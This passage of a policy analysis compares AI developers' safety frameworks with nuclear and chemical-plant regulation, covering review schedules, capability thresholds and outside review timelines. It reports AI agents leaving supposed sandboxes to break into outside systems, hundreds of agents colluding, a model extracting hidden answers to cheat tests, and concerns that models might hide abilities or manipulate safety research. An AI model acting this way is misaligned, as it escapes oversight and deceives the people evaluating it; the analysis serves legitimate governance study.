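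SB 53 only partly follows this advice. It puts duties on companies and uses revenue to exclude small ones, but most of those duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a large developer trained one model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another with 1.1 × 10²⁶, only the second would need a transparency report, even if the first were more dangerous. A purely company-based test would treat both models the same way. A Michigan bill comes closer to such a test. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

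One objection to company-based regulation is that a small company may build a dangerous model, and falling costs make this more likely. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Regulating the largest companies first does not restrain the companies that catch up, but it can still give everyone else some warning, since a new danger will probably appear in the largest companies' models before cheaper models catch up.

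Measures of size can also lag. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could stay below the threshold indefinitely. Spending on research, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would cover that laboratory, but it might also cover a big company whose AI research is harmless. California avoids covering such a company by also requiring a model to meet a compute threshold, but this means a developer escapes most of the duties if either threshold is not met.

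Reason Foundation worries that if every state writes its own definition of a frontier developer, companies will have to follow many different sets of rules. It would prefer states to use shared national and international standards.

Events in 2026 support Ball and Ramakrishnan's view of which companies to cover. The compute threshold missed leading models from a company that everybody agrees is at the frontier, and a spending test would not have. But a company-based test may still need some test for models, because a company has to know which changes require a new report. The code's list of events is a better guide to that than the company's budget or training compute.

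### A new model four months after the yearly review

Suppose a developer operates in California, New York and the EU, has revenue well above $500 million and has signed the EU code. It uses one framework everywhere, like METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws on both the code and SB 53. The developer completes its yearly review on 1 March 2027 and plans to release a stronger model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on 1 July.

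If the existing framework already deals with everything the new model can do, the company only has to produce the documents about the model and does not have to review the framework again. But suppose tests in May reveal a danger that the framework does not mention. Under the code, the company now has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate and must assess it early. The company adds a capability threshold, and the new version of the framework takes effect on 14 June.

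| Date | What falls due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2027 | The amended framework, unredacted, with a log of changes | The EU's AI Office |
| 30 June | The quarterly summary of any risk assessments on internal use, if the company reports at the end of each quarter | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| 1 July | The model report, or an interim version if the AI Office accepts a delay | The AI Office |
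| 1 July | The transparency report, which can be part of the system card | The public |
| 14 July | The amended framework, with reasons for the change | The public, under Californian and New York law |
| About 22 July | The full model report, if the company sent an interim one | The AI Office |
| 1 January 2028 | An updated model report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and no exception applies | The AI Office |
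| 1 March 2028 | The next yearly framework review, unless the company has done a full one since | Nobody, unless the framework changes |

The public might not see the new threshold until 14 July, 13 days after the release of the model that made it necessary. The AI Office would have the framework earlier, but might not receive the full model report until three weeks after customers began using the model. If staff had been using the model since mid-April, California would have received its first summary of the internal risks about 11 weeks later, one day before the release.

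The last date is slightly uncertain because the code counts the 12 months from when the company puts "the model" on the market, but doesn't specify how this applies when a company releases several models under one framework. A cautious company would keep to the earliest date.

If the company had trained the model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the company would not have to provide a transparency report or a summary of its internal use. The deadlines for the AI Office would stay the same, because the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

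### Beside the Seveso rules

A yearly review looks less strict when the speed of change is considered, even though it is more frequent than a five-year one. At its 2025 pace, Anthropic would release between five and six leading models from one yearly review to the next. To match that number in five years, a chemical site would have to make a significant change about every 11 months. Under Seveso, the operator would have to review its safety report and send the authority any updates before each change, whereas California and New York allow a developer to publish a changed framework up to 30 days after changing it.

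| Rules | Longest time between reviews of the plan | What requires an earlier review | When outsiders receive a changed plan | Reports on individual changes or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Five years | A major accident at the site, important new facts or technical knowledge, or a significant modification | Before a significant modification; otherwise without delay | None separate from the safety report |
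| California's SB 53 | One year | Whatever the developer's own framework specifies | Within 30 days of a material modification | Transparency report by the release date; summaries on internal use every three months or on another agreed timetable |
| EU code of practice | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it | Within five business days of confirmation | Model report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates after listed events and, for the most capable models, every six months with exceptions |
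| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | One year | Whatever the developer's own framework specifies | Within 30 days of a material modification | Transparency report |

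## Can a plan cover capabilities that did not exist when it was written?

A plan can cover a capability that does not exist yet if somebody has already named it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote down the safeguards it would use if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and in 2025 it put them in place. Plans are much weaker against dangers that nobody has described. In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems, a possibility their frameworks had covered only partly or not at all.

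Developers have tried to plan for future capabilities in three ways. They decide in advance how they will respond if a model reaches a stated level of ability, promise to write the next part of the plan before they need it, or make a general commitment to look for new risks.

### If a model can do this, then the company does that

When Anthropic wrote its first framework, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026, Anthropic noted, they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long series of actions, and each new ability had brought new risks. The company could not have described all this in 2023, so it wrote **if-then commitments**. If a model passed a certain capability threshold, then the company would need stricter safeguards. Such a commitment does not require predicting when an ability will arrive, but its writer must name the ability, find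 a test for it, and know which safeguards would be enough.

The test also has to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed to set its tests so that a model would fail them while it still needed about six times as much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) to become dangerous. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that barely passed one round would still need about 1.5 times as much (6 ÷ 4) at the next round to become dangerous, so training could continue for a while during the tests. If a model failed and the stricter safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already become dangerous, the company would lock down access to it, and senior executives would consider deleting it.

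This arithmetic only works if somebody knows roughly where the danger level is. A year later, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing was not mature enough for anyone to work out how large it should be.

The approach has had one partial success, with chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic set the goal before it had a model that needed the safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's models now resist attempts to bypass their safeguards on these subjects far better than they would have without the policy. Anthropic had to make filters work inside every product, get partner companies to run the same ones, and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Teams with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly committed to the goal. Karnofsky helped run this effort, so his assessment is not independent, and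 he is unsure whether the result was worth the work.

Anthropic's first policy was less successful with models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, because the company identified a real ability but chose the wrong response to it. The policy required stricter safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a list of relevant tasks. By October 2024, the company had decided that this level of ability did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

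Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under its policy in May 2025, the company treated a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons that month. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

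Erring on the side of caution is sensible when the safeguards are affordable. A false alarm then costs some money and annoys some customers. At the next threshold, a false alarm could have stopped the company's development for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the company's models had not reached that threshold, although he does not think it made any unreasonable calls. So the same rule for handling doubt can work well at one threshold and badly at the next.

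Vague wording makes it harder to tell where a threshold lies. Pistillo mentions OpenAI's 2023 threshold of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which careful readers could easily interpret differently. The problem is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored 10 per cent or less for quantifying their thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more specific. It requires a gain as large as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such a gain took in 2024, sustained for several months.

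A precise threshold is no use if the company removes it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds. That July, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Pistillo would like standards bodies to break each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills it requires. For example, a model that cannot tell when people are watching it would presumably struggle to deceive them systematically. Developers could test for these skills sooner and with less argument about the results. Anthropic used a checkpoint of this type for automated AI research. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company considered it safe to assume that it could not do a researcher's job. But standards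 bodies can only break down dangers that someone has already identified, so the method gives earlier warning of known dangers but does not reveal new ones.

### The promise to define level 4

Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. The highest biosafety level covers specific germs that already exist, so whoever wrote its rules knew what they had to contain. The higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built, and in 2023 Anthropic described its approach as "building the airplane while flying it".

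The plan defined levels 2 and 3 and included a commitment to define level 4 before training the first level-3 model. This meant describing the abilities that would put a model at level 4 and the tests that would warn of them. Level 5 would be defined before training a level-4 model, and so on, so the definitions would always be one level ahead of the models being trained. The plan also gave an early guess that a level-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, might be able to spread and avoid being shut down in the real world, or might greatly boost a hostile AI programme.

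In October 2024 Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would require level-4 safeguards. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the next level in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come grouped in levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it moved to a higher set of safeguards. Within two months it used its level-3 safeguards for the first time.

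The revision that withdrew the promise also set thresholds for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic had therefore described the main dangers beyond level 3 before it needed the level-3 safeguards, but not what it would do about them. In May 2025, it expected the threshold for state weapons programmes to require level-4 safeguards and planned to explain what these were "in a future update". Under the original promise, the company and anyone watching it would have had a whole level's warning. Now Anthropic only had to identify the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold, so it could finish writing them just before that model arrived.

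That update never came. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped defining future levels because it had found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". For each threshold, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that even a well-funded team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It still uses the old levels, but only to describe the protections it already has.

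Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* helps to explain why nobody filled in the details of level 4. People at Anthropic generally understood that level 4 would mean protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant abilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing or doing something almost as drastic. Staff could gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope for the best. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

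Anthropic's incentives therefore changed while level 4 was still undefined. In 2023 the company could not know which definition would be convenient, but by 2025 it had a good idea. Reactor companies also postpone details, but they cannot run the plant until the NRC has examined the final report. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to withdraw its promise.

Other companies have also left out details for the most dangerous models. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI described in detail how it would secure models with "High" capability but not those with "Critical" capability, the level above. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, specified safeguards against misuse for only the first three of its four levels.

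There is a reasonable argument for leaving them out. Karnofsky now thinks that binding commitments about the future are harder to get right than he expected, and that a wrong one can divert effort from something better. Anthropic's policy heavily emphasized preventing theft of its models, and he worries that this led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be practical when nobody knows which precautions will work, but they object that outsiders cannot judge whether a company is ready for a danger if it has not said what it would do.

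A developer could also make promises that cover a much shorter period. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company that looks only one month ahead. It pays a "red team" to try to get round its safeguards, measures how long this takes, and uses the results to estimate how much the model increases the risk of a large-scale attack by an amateur. The red team keeps working after the release, so the company can keep updating its estimate. The company must also be able to fix a problem, or restrict the model, within a month of noticing that the risk is rising.

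Suppose the company will accept 100 units of risk and the model now adds 40. If the total might reach 90 within a month of all the safeguards suddenly failing, the company can leave the model running because it would have time to react. If the total could reach 110 in that month, the company has to act now, even though today's risk is 40. The company never has to predict what attackers will be able to do next year. This approach suits a product that changes quickly, but it requires constant work and good estimates. It also relies on the claim that the model could cause this kind of harm only through one known route. The monthly updates would detect a new way of tricking the model but could miss an entirely different danger.

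### A duty to look for new dangers

Under Seveso III, a chemical company has to show that it has identified its major-accident hazards, whatever they are. OpenAI once made a comparable commitment. In an early version of its framework, it said that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to find and add new ones. OpenAI has since dropped that commitment, according to Stelling and colleagues. Nine of the 12 companies they assessed scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 indicated that their red teams might come across new risks, and Nvidia said that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding new categories of risk.

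These scores measure what companies have promised in their frameworks, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in research published in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the frameworks because they could not tell whether it had continued. They also deliberately set a demanding standard. Even so, the frameworks contain almost nothing that obliges a company to search.

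Companies have no agreed method of searching, so they disagree about what belongs on the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. Anthropic then said it recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but did not understand it well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months after OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's criteria for including a risk in its framework make new dangers hard to add. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is understandable, since a company cannot set a threshold for something it cannot measure. But a newly discovered danger is usually hard to measure because nobody has had time to develop a test. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded models that act or copy themselves autonomously partly because the research on them was immature.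 If every company waited for mature research, a danger could become serious before any framework covered it.

One answer is to keep a second list of dangers that the company is watching but cannot yet define. Anthropic's 2025 list had a single entry, "cyber operations", meaning the ability to greatly improve or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic set no threshold for this ability, but promised to consult experts, test its models, document important results and consider restricting access to the most capable models. The version of its plan that took effect in July 2026 had neither a watch list nor a threshold for cyberattacks.

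Adding a category does not necessarily make a plan more precise. When Google DeepMind added manipulation, its framework covered all four areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. But in the same revision, it merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one broader definition. It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research. These two changes made it harder for readers to tell whether a model had reached a threshold.

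### "An accident of a different type"

Each time American reactor operators change a plant, they must check the change against the eight criteria in section 50.59. One is whether it could create a type of accident that the final safety analysis report does not cover. If it could, the operator needs the NRC's approval. This question seems well suited to AI. Before releasing a model, a developer would ask whether it could cause a type of accident that the company had not analysed.

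To answer this question, the developer needs a list of the accidents it has already analysed. The table applies the question to some abilities that a hypothetical new model might have, using Anthropic's list of July 2026 and Stelling and colleagues' description of Google DeepMind's list of September 2025.

| The new model could... | Is it on Anthropic's list? | Is it on Google DeepMind's list? |
|---|---|---|
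| help a science graduate make a known biological weapon | Yes | Yes |
| secretly sabotage the training of its successor | Yes | Probably, under reasoning that people cannot monitor |
| manipulate people on a large scale | No | Yes |
| help criminals break into a company's network | No | Yes |
| break into a company's network without anyone asking it to | Only if it could greatly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Only if "cyberattacks" includes attacks that nobody ordered |

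The same model might therefore need approval at one company and not at the other. The NRC had this problem in the 1990s, when whether a modification needed approval could depend on how much detail a plant's safety report contained. The AI companies' lists differ in which subjects they cover, as well as in detail.

As the last row shows, whether an accident counts as a different type depends on how broad the categories are. A category as broad as "misaligned AI" would cover almost every accident caused by a model's own behaviour. If the company instead described each accident narrowly, almost every new model could cause a different type, and the company would constantly be asking for approval. A reactor's safety report limits this problem by describing what fails first in particular accidents, how the equipment responds, and how much radiation could escape. An engineer can then compare a new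 sequence of events with those in the report.

AI frameworks rarely go that far. They mostly list areas of risk and contain few analyses of possible accidents. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied monitor between two and four areas, usually without explaining why they chose those and not others. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete accounts of how a catastrophe might unfold. xAI, for example, divides the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company had published estimates of how likely and how severe its scenarios were.

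An incomplete list could make reviews stricter, because more things would count as new. But somebody has to think of an accident before noticing that it is missing from the list. If nobody at the company imagines that a group of models might cooperate in an unexpected way, the review won't count it as new, however short the list is. Chemical companies have systematic methods for identifying possible accidents, such as the HAZOP study that found a new cause of an accident at Chevron Oronite. Pistillo mentions two techniques that AI companies could borrow: structured rounds of questions to a panel of experts, and diagrams that trace a harm back to its possible causes. Neither guarantees a complete list, but they would at least give a reviewer something else to inspect.

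### The incidents of summer 2026

The disclosures between July and September 2026 are a rare test of plans that were already published. METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

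Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

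Anthropic's policy at the time of these disclosures contained four thresholds. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, and one concerned automated research. The fourth, which comes closest to covering the incidents, concerned misaligned AI systems in "high-stakes settings". Anthropic describes these as systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company expected this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The incidents involved misaligned models inside an AI company, but the models did not sabotage Anthropic's work, the victims were outsiders, and the harm was far short of a global catastrophe.

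Other companies' frameworks did cover cyberattacks. The version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a detailed scenario in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. The scenario gave criminal purposes for the attack, such as demanding a ransom or stealing valuable secrets. A reader could have learned from it that a model might one day be able to enter a company's systems, but less easily that this might happen during the developer's own safety test. OpenAI's framework listed several relevant dangers separately, including models that work alone for long periods and models that undermine safeguards, but neither of those quite describes hundreds of agents acting together.

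In some ways, Anthropic foresaw later events better in its 2023 policy than in the one in force three years later. It gave a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as an example of a risk that arises before any release. For level-3 models, it promised to log internal use and monitor the logs for unexpected attempts by AI systems to take actions in the real world. It also warned that it could be hard to predict what "a large collection of models working together" would be able to do. The warnings about escape and about models working together describe fairly well what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

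So people had foreseen the general danger, but the idea was lost in later revisions. The remark about many models working together was an aside about the difficulty of designing level-4 tests, and the company later abandoned its promise to define level 4. It moved cyberattacks to a watch list and then left them out. A company that often revises its framework can lose good warnings along with outdated ones, and a change log may not show this, because it records the decisions the company considered important.

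It would be unfair to say the frameworks failed completely. They were meant to prevent catastrophes, and a break-in that injured nobody may have been less serious than the harms they were meant to cover. Anthropic also has separate rules for less extreme risks. But industrial regulators treat near misses as a reason to review a plan, because the same weakness could lead to something worse. A model that treats a real company as part of an exercise could do much more damage if it did the same with a hospital.

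### Reviewing the developer instead of the prediction

Plans are poor at naming new dangers, but a reviewer can still examine in advance how the developer works. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before it enters service are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI safety cases proposed so far for relying too much on tests of the finished model, which amounts to arguing that a model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They would also examine choices about training, what managers considered before adopting a new design, and the organisation around the model. Some researchers have suggested that a company's culture matters mainly for weaker systems, but Feakins and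 colleagues think it may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

Many questions about a developer's process do not depend on what the next model can do. In June 2026, a reviewer could have asked who can stop a test, whether that person reports to someone who wants the model released soon, who checks that a test system is isolated, and how quickly anyone would notice if it were not. None of these questions required foreseeing a particular incident. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies have the most to learn from one another about governance. A framework that combined the best existing commitments on governance would score 75 per cent, against 39 per cent for one that combined the best on analysing risk. Board committees, risk officers and internal audits are familiar from other industries, whereas reliable ways of measuring the risk from AI may not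 exist yet.

Writing for a reviewer can also improve the process. Karnofsky found that preparing Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards brought together information from many parts of the company and exposed the weakest points. Afterwards, when somebody proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next version.

The case against advance review is that a process that looks good on paper may prevent very little. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the 12 companies, at 34 per cent, and OpenAI came second with 33, but both later had serious incidents. This comparison is weak, because companies with stronger models and more ambitious tests have more opportunities for incidents, and other companies may have had some they did not notice or disclose. Still, nobody can point to evidence that companies with better frameworks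 have fewer incidents. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided, and a procedural review can easily become part of that paperwork. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy, for instance, covers whether the company followed its main procedures and expressly excludes whether the results were good.

A more troubling objection is that a new AI model, unlike a new valve, might undermine the process meant to catch its dangers. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a level-4 model might be able to hide its abilities during some tests. In its current policy, Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence once those systems can manipulate it. A process that a reviewer approved before models had that ability might no longer work once they have it.

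Advance review is still worth having, because the objections are mostly reasons to do it differently. A reviewer who only compares a new model with a list of known dangers will miss dangers that aren't on the list. Approval of a process should lapse when models become able to interfere with it. Reviewers also have to check more than the documents. If a reviewer had asked Anthropic for its test procedures before the incidents, Anthropic would presumably have said that the models were working in a simulation. The reviewer would have had to check the connection to discover that the models could reach the internet.

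## Can outside reviewers finish before the next model arrives?

Outside reviewers can run a set of tests on a new AI model in about two weeks, but they usually need two months or more to examine a developer's whole argument about a risk. In 2025 the median time between releases of leading models was 65.5 days at Anthropic and 72.5 days at OpenAI, so a thorough review often ends after the next model has come out.

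### Two weeks with a model

In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They published their findings on Claude 28 days after Anthropic released it, and their findings on o1 13 days after OpenAI released it. The institutes routinely got round Claude's built-in safeguards, but they called their results preliminary because they had limited time. The companies volunteered for the tests and did not need anyone's consent to release the models.

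METR has tested models since 2023 and lists the dates in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 30 October 2024, eight days after Anthropic replaced that model with the updated one. In 2025, its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 came out on the day each model was released, because OpenAI had given METR access beforehand.

Early access is usually short. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It assessed only whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, not whether the company had followed its own policy or whether the model had the right goals. METR also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and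 an employee interview.

More days would not always have helped. METR (2026) quickly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. It couldn't find one, and would have had to write harder tasks first. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on how the results fitted the long-term trend and partly on further information from Anthropic.

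With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was cheating. METR (2026) caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
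|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. So in each of these cases the reviewers met the deadline partly by trusting the developer's figures.

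A review finished well before a model's release can also be out of date by the time it is published. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote down its observations on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic published the system card. By the time METR's summary appeared, it had completed a much larger study of Anthropic and referred readers to that instead.

### Two months with a risk report

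A review of a risk report covers more than a test does. The reviewer reads the developer's argument, asks for the evidence behind it and decides whether the conclusion follows. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR later said it had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report while METR was still reviewing it, and METR published reviews of both versions.

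METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader, covering AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The table adds three reviews from METR's dated list of its work.

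| Subject of the review | Start of the count | METR's publication date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026, the date of the report | 12 March | 29 |
| Agents inside four companies | 16 March, the end of the period METR assessed | 19 May | 64 |
| Automated research, in Anthropic's February Risk Report | 24 February, when the report was public | 8 May | 73 |
| Misalignment, in Anthropic's August Risk Report | 14 August, when Anthropic published it | 20 October | 67 |
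| Automated research, in the same August report | 14 August | 5 November | 83 |

These figures measure the material's age when METR published, which may differ from how long METR worked on it. Three of the five are longer than Anthropic's median gap between models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 between the August report and METR's last review of it.

The slower reviews found things that a quick test would have missed. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and badly framed to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion in May because of evidence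 that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

The delay therefore improved the evidence, but only because people had been using the model for three months. If the model had been dangerous, they might have found out through an accident. A late review helps correct the next risk report but does little to prevent harm from the model it covers.

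Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a faster timetable. An outside reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, so the review could take 37 days and finish before the next model arrives, if releases continue at the 2025 pace. The reviewer assesses the information, the reasoning and the redactions, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board sees the report.

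Thirty days is a short time to review the August report, which runs to 186 pages according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger. Anthropic can divide the sections among outside specialists, which should save time but might leave nobody outside the company to judge how the sections fit together.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review can be private, or if a report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in November that the threshold had been met but didn't name a model that had crossed it, so a strict reader could argue that the policy doesn't yet require a review unless the trust asks for one. Anthropic has been arranging outside reviews anyway.

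### Evidence that cannot be hurried

The clearest example is a "wet-lab" trial, which tests whether a model helps people do laboratory biology. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests, but a model that knows the answers may still be little help to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign beginners to work with the model or with only ordinary sources, then compare how many in each group complete harmless tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones.

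If 10 per cent of beginners succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. All 400 need training, supervision and laboratory space, and the experiments have to wait for cells to grow. If recruitment, laboratory work and analysis took five months, Anthropic would release two more leading models before the study ended, at its 2025 pace.

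Stronger models overtook the trial that Anthropic supported, and its results were ambiguous anyway.

A trial can still be useful after a newer model replaces the one it tested. If the older model clearly helped beginners, a stronger model with similar safeguards probably would too, so the finding is still a good reason for caution. A finding that the older model did not help is much weaker evidence about its successor. Researchers could also use the trial to check which quick-test scores best predicted success in the laboratory. That would speed up later reviews if the same scores still predicted success with stronger models.

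Harder software tests have a similar limit because METR has to time people on each task. For a 270-hour task, one expert working 40 hours a week would need almost seven weeks to produce one measurement. METR can prepare such tasks in advance, but it has to start before it knows which model it will test with them.

### How many examiners are there?

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and technical experts. Only some worked on the safety of the most advanced models, since the office also promotes AI research and its use in industry. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff but no legal power to demand access or stop a release. Its American counterpart was smaller and also relied on voluntary agreements.

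The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff at about the same time, or about 30 for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, although some of them regulate other uses of radioactive material. It can recruit people who have spent their careers running or designing reactors. Experience with frontier models is mostly confined to a few companies, which pay far more than governments do. The AI Act partly compensates for this by letting the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

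The work may require fewer people than this comparison suggests. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. At the 2025 pace, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together release about 13 leading models a year. Assessing each one at that scale would take about 360 person-weeks, which is a year's work for eight people. If four risks each needed that much attention, the work would require 32 people.

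An authority could probably hire 32 specialists if it paid enough, and they could examine every model. Each examination would still take eleven weeks, because a larger team cannot make a company answer questions sooner or shorten a long experiment. Extra staff mainly keep models from waiting in a queue for review. To finish before the next release, reviewers have to do less work on each model, start earlier or prepare more of the evidence in advance.

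### Reviewing only the difference

A reviewer who has already examined one model can concentrate on what is new in the next, as Anthropic does in its own assessments. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts in making novel weapons.

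This shortens the examination and need not make the reviewer less independent, but the earlier examination has to be finished and sound. On misalignment, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, refers back to the August Risk Report. METR published its review of that part of the report four weeks later. Until then, anyone relying on the comparison was relying on an argument for which METR had not yet published its review.

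Differences between two models are also harder to find than differences between two versions of a chemical plant. An engineer can list the plant's new pipes and valves, but no such list exists for a newly trained model, so the reviewer has to find the differences by testing. A test that both models pass easily will show none, and an average score can hide changes in opposite directions. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

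The developer usually chooses which earlier model to compare a new one with, so small changes can add up across releases, as they can in a reactor. An independent reviewer could instead compare every new model with the same fully reviewed one, and order another full review once the total difference became too large.

### Evaluators inside the company

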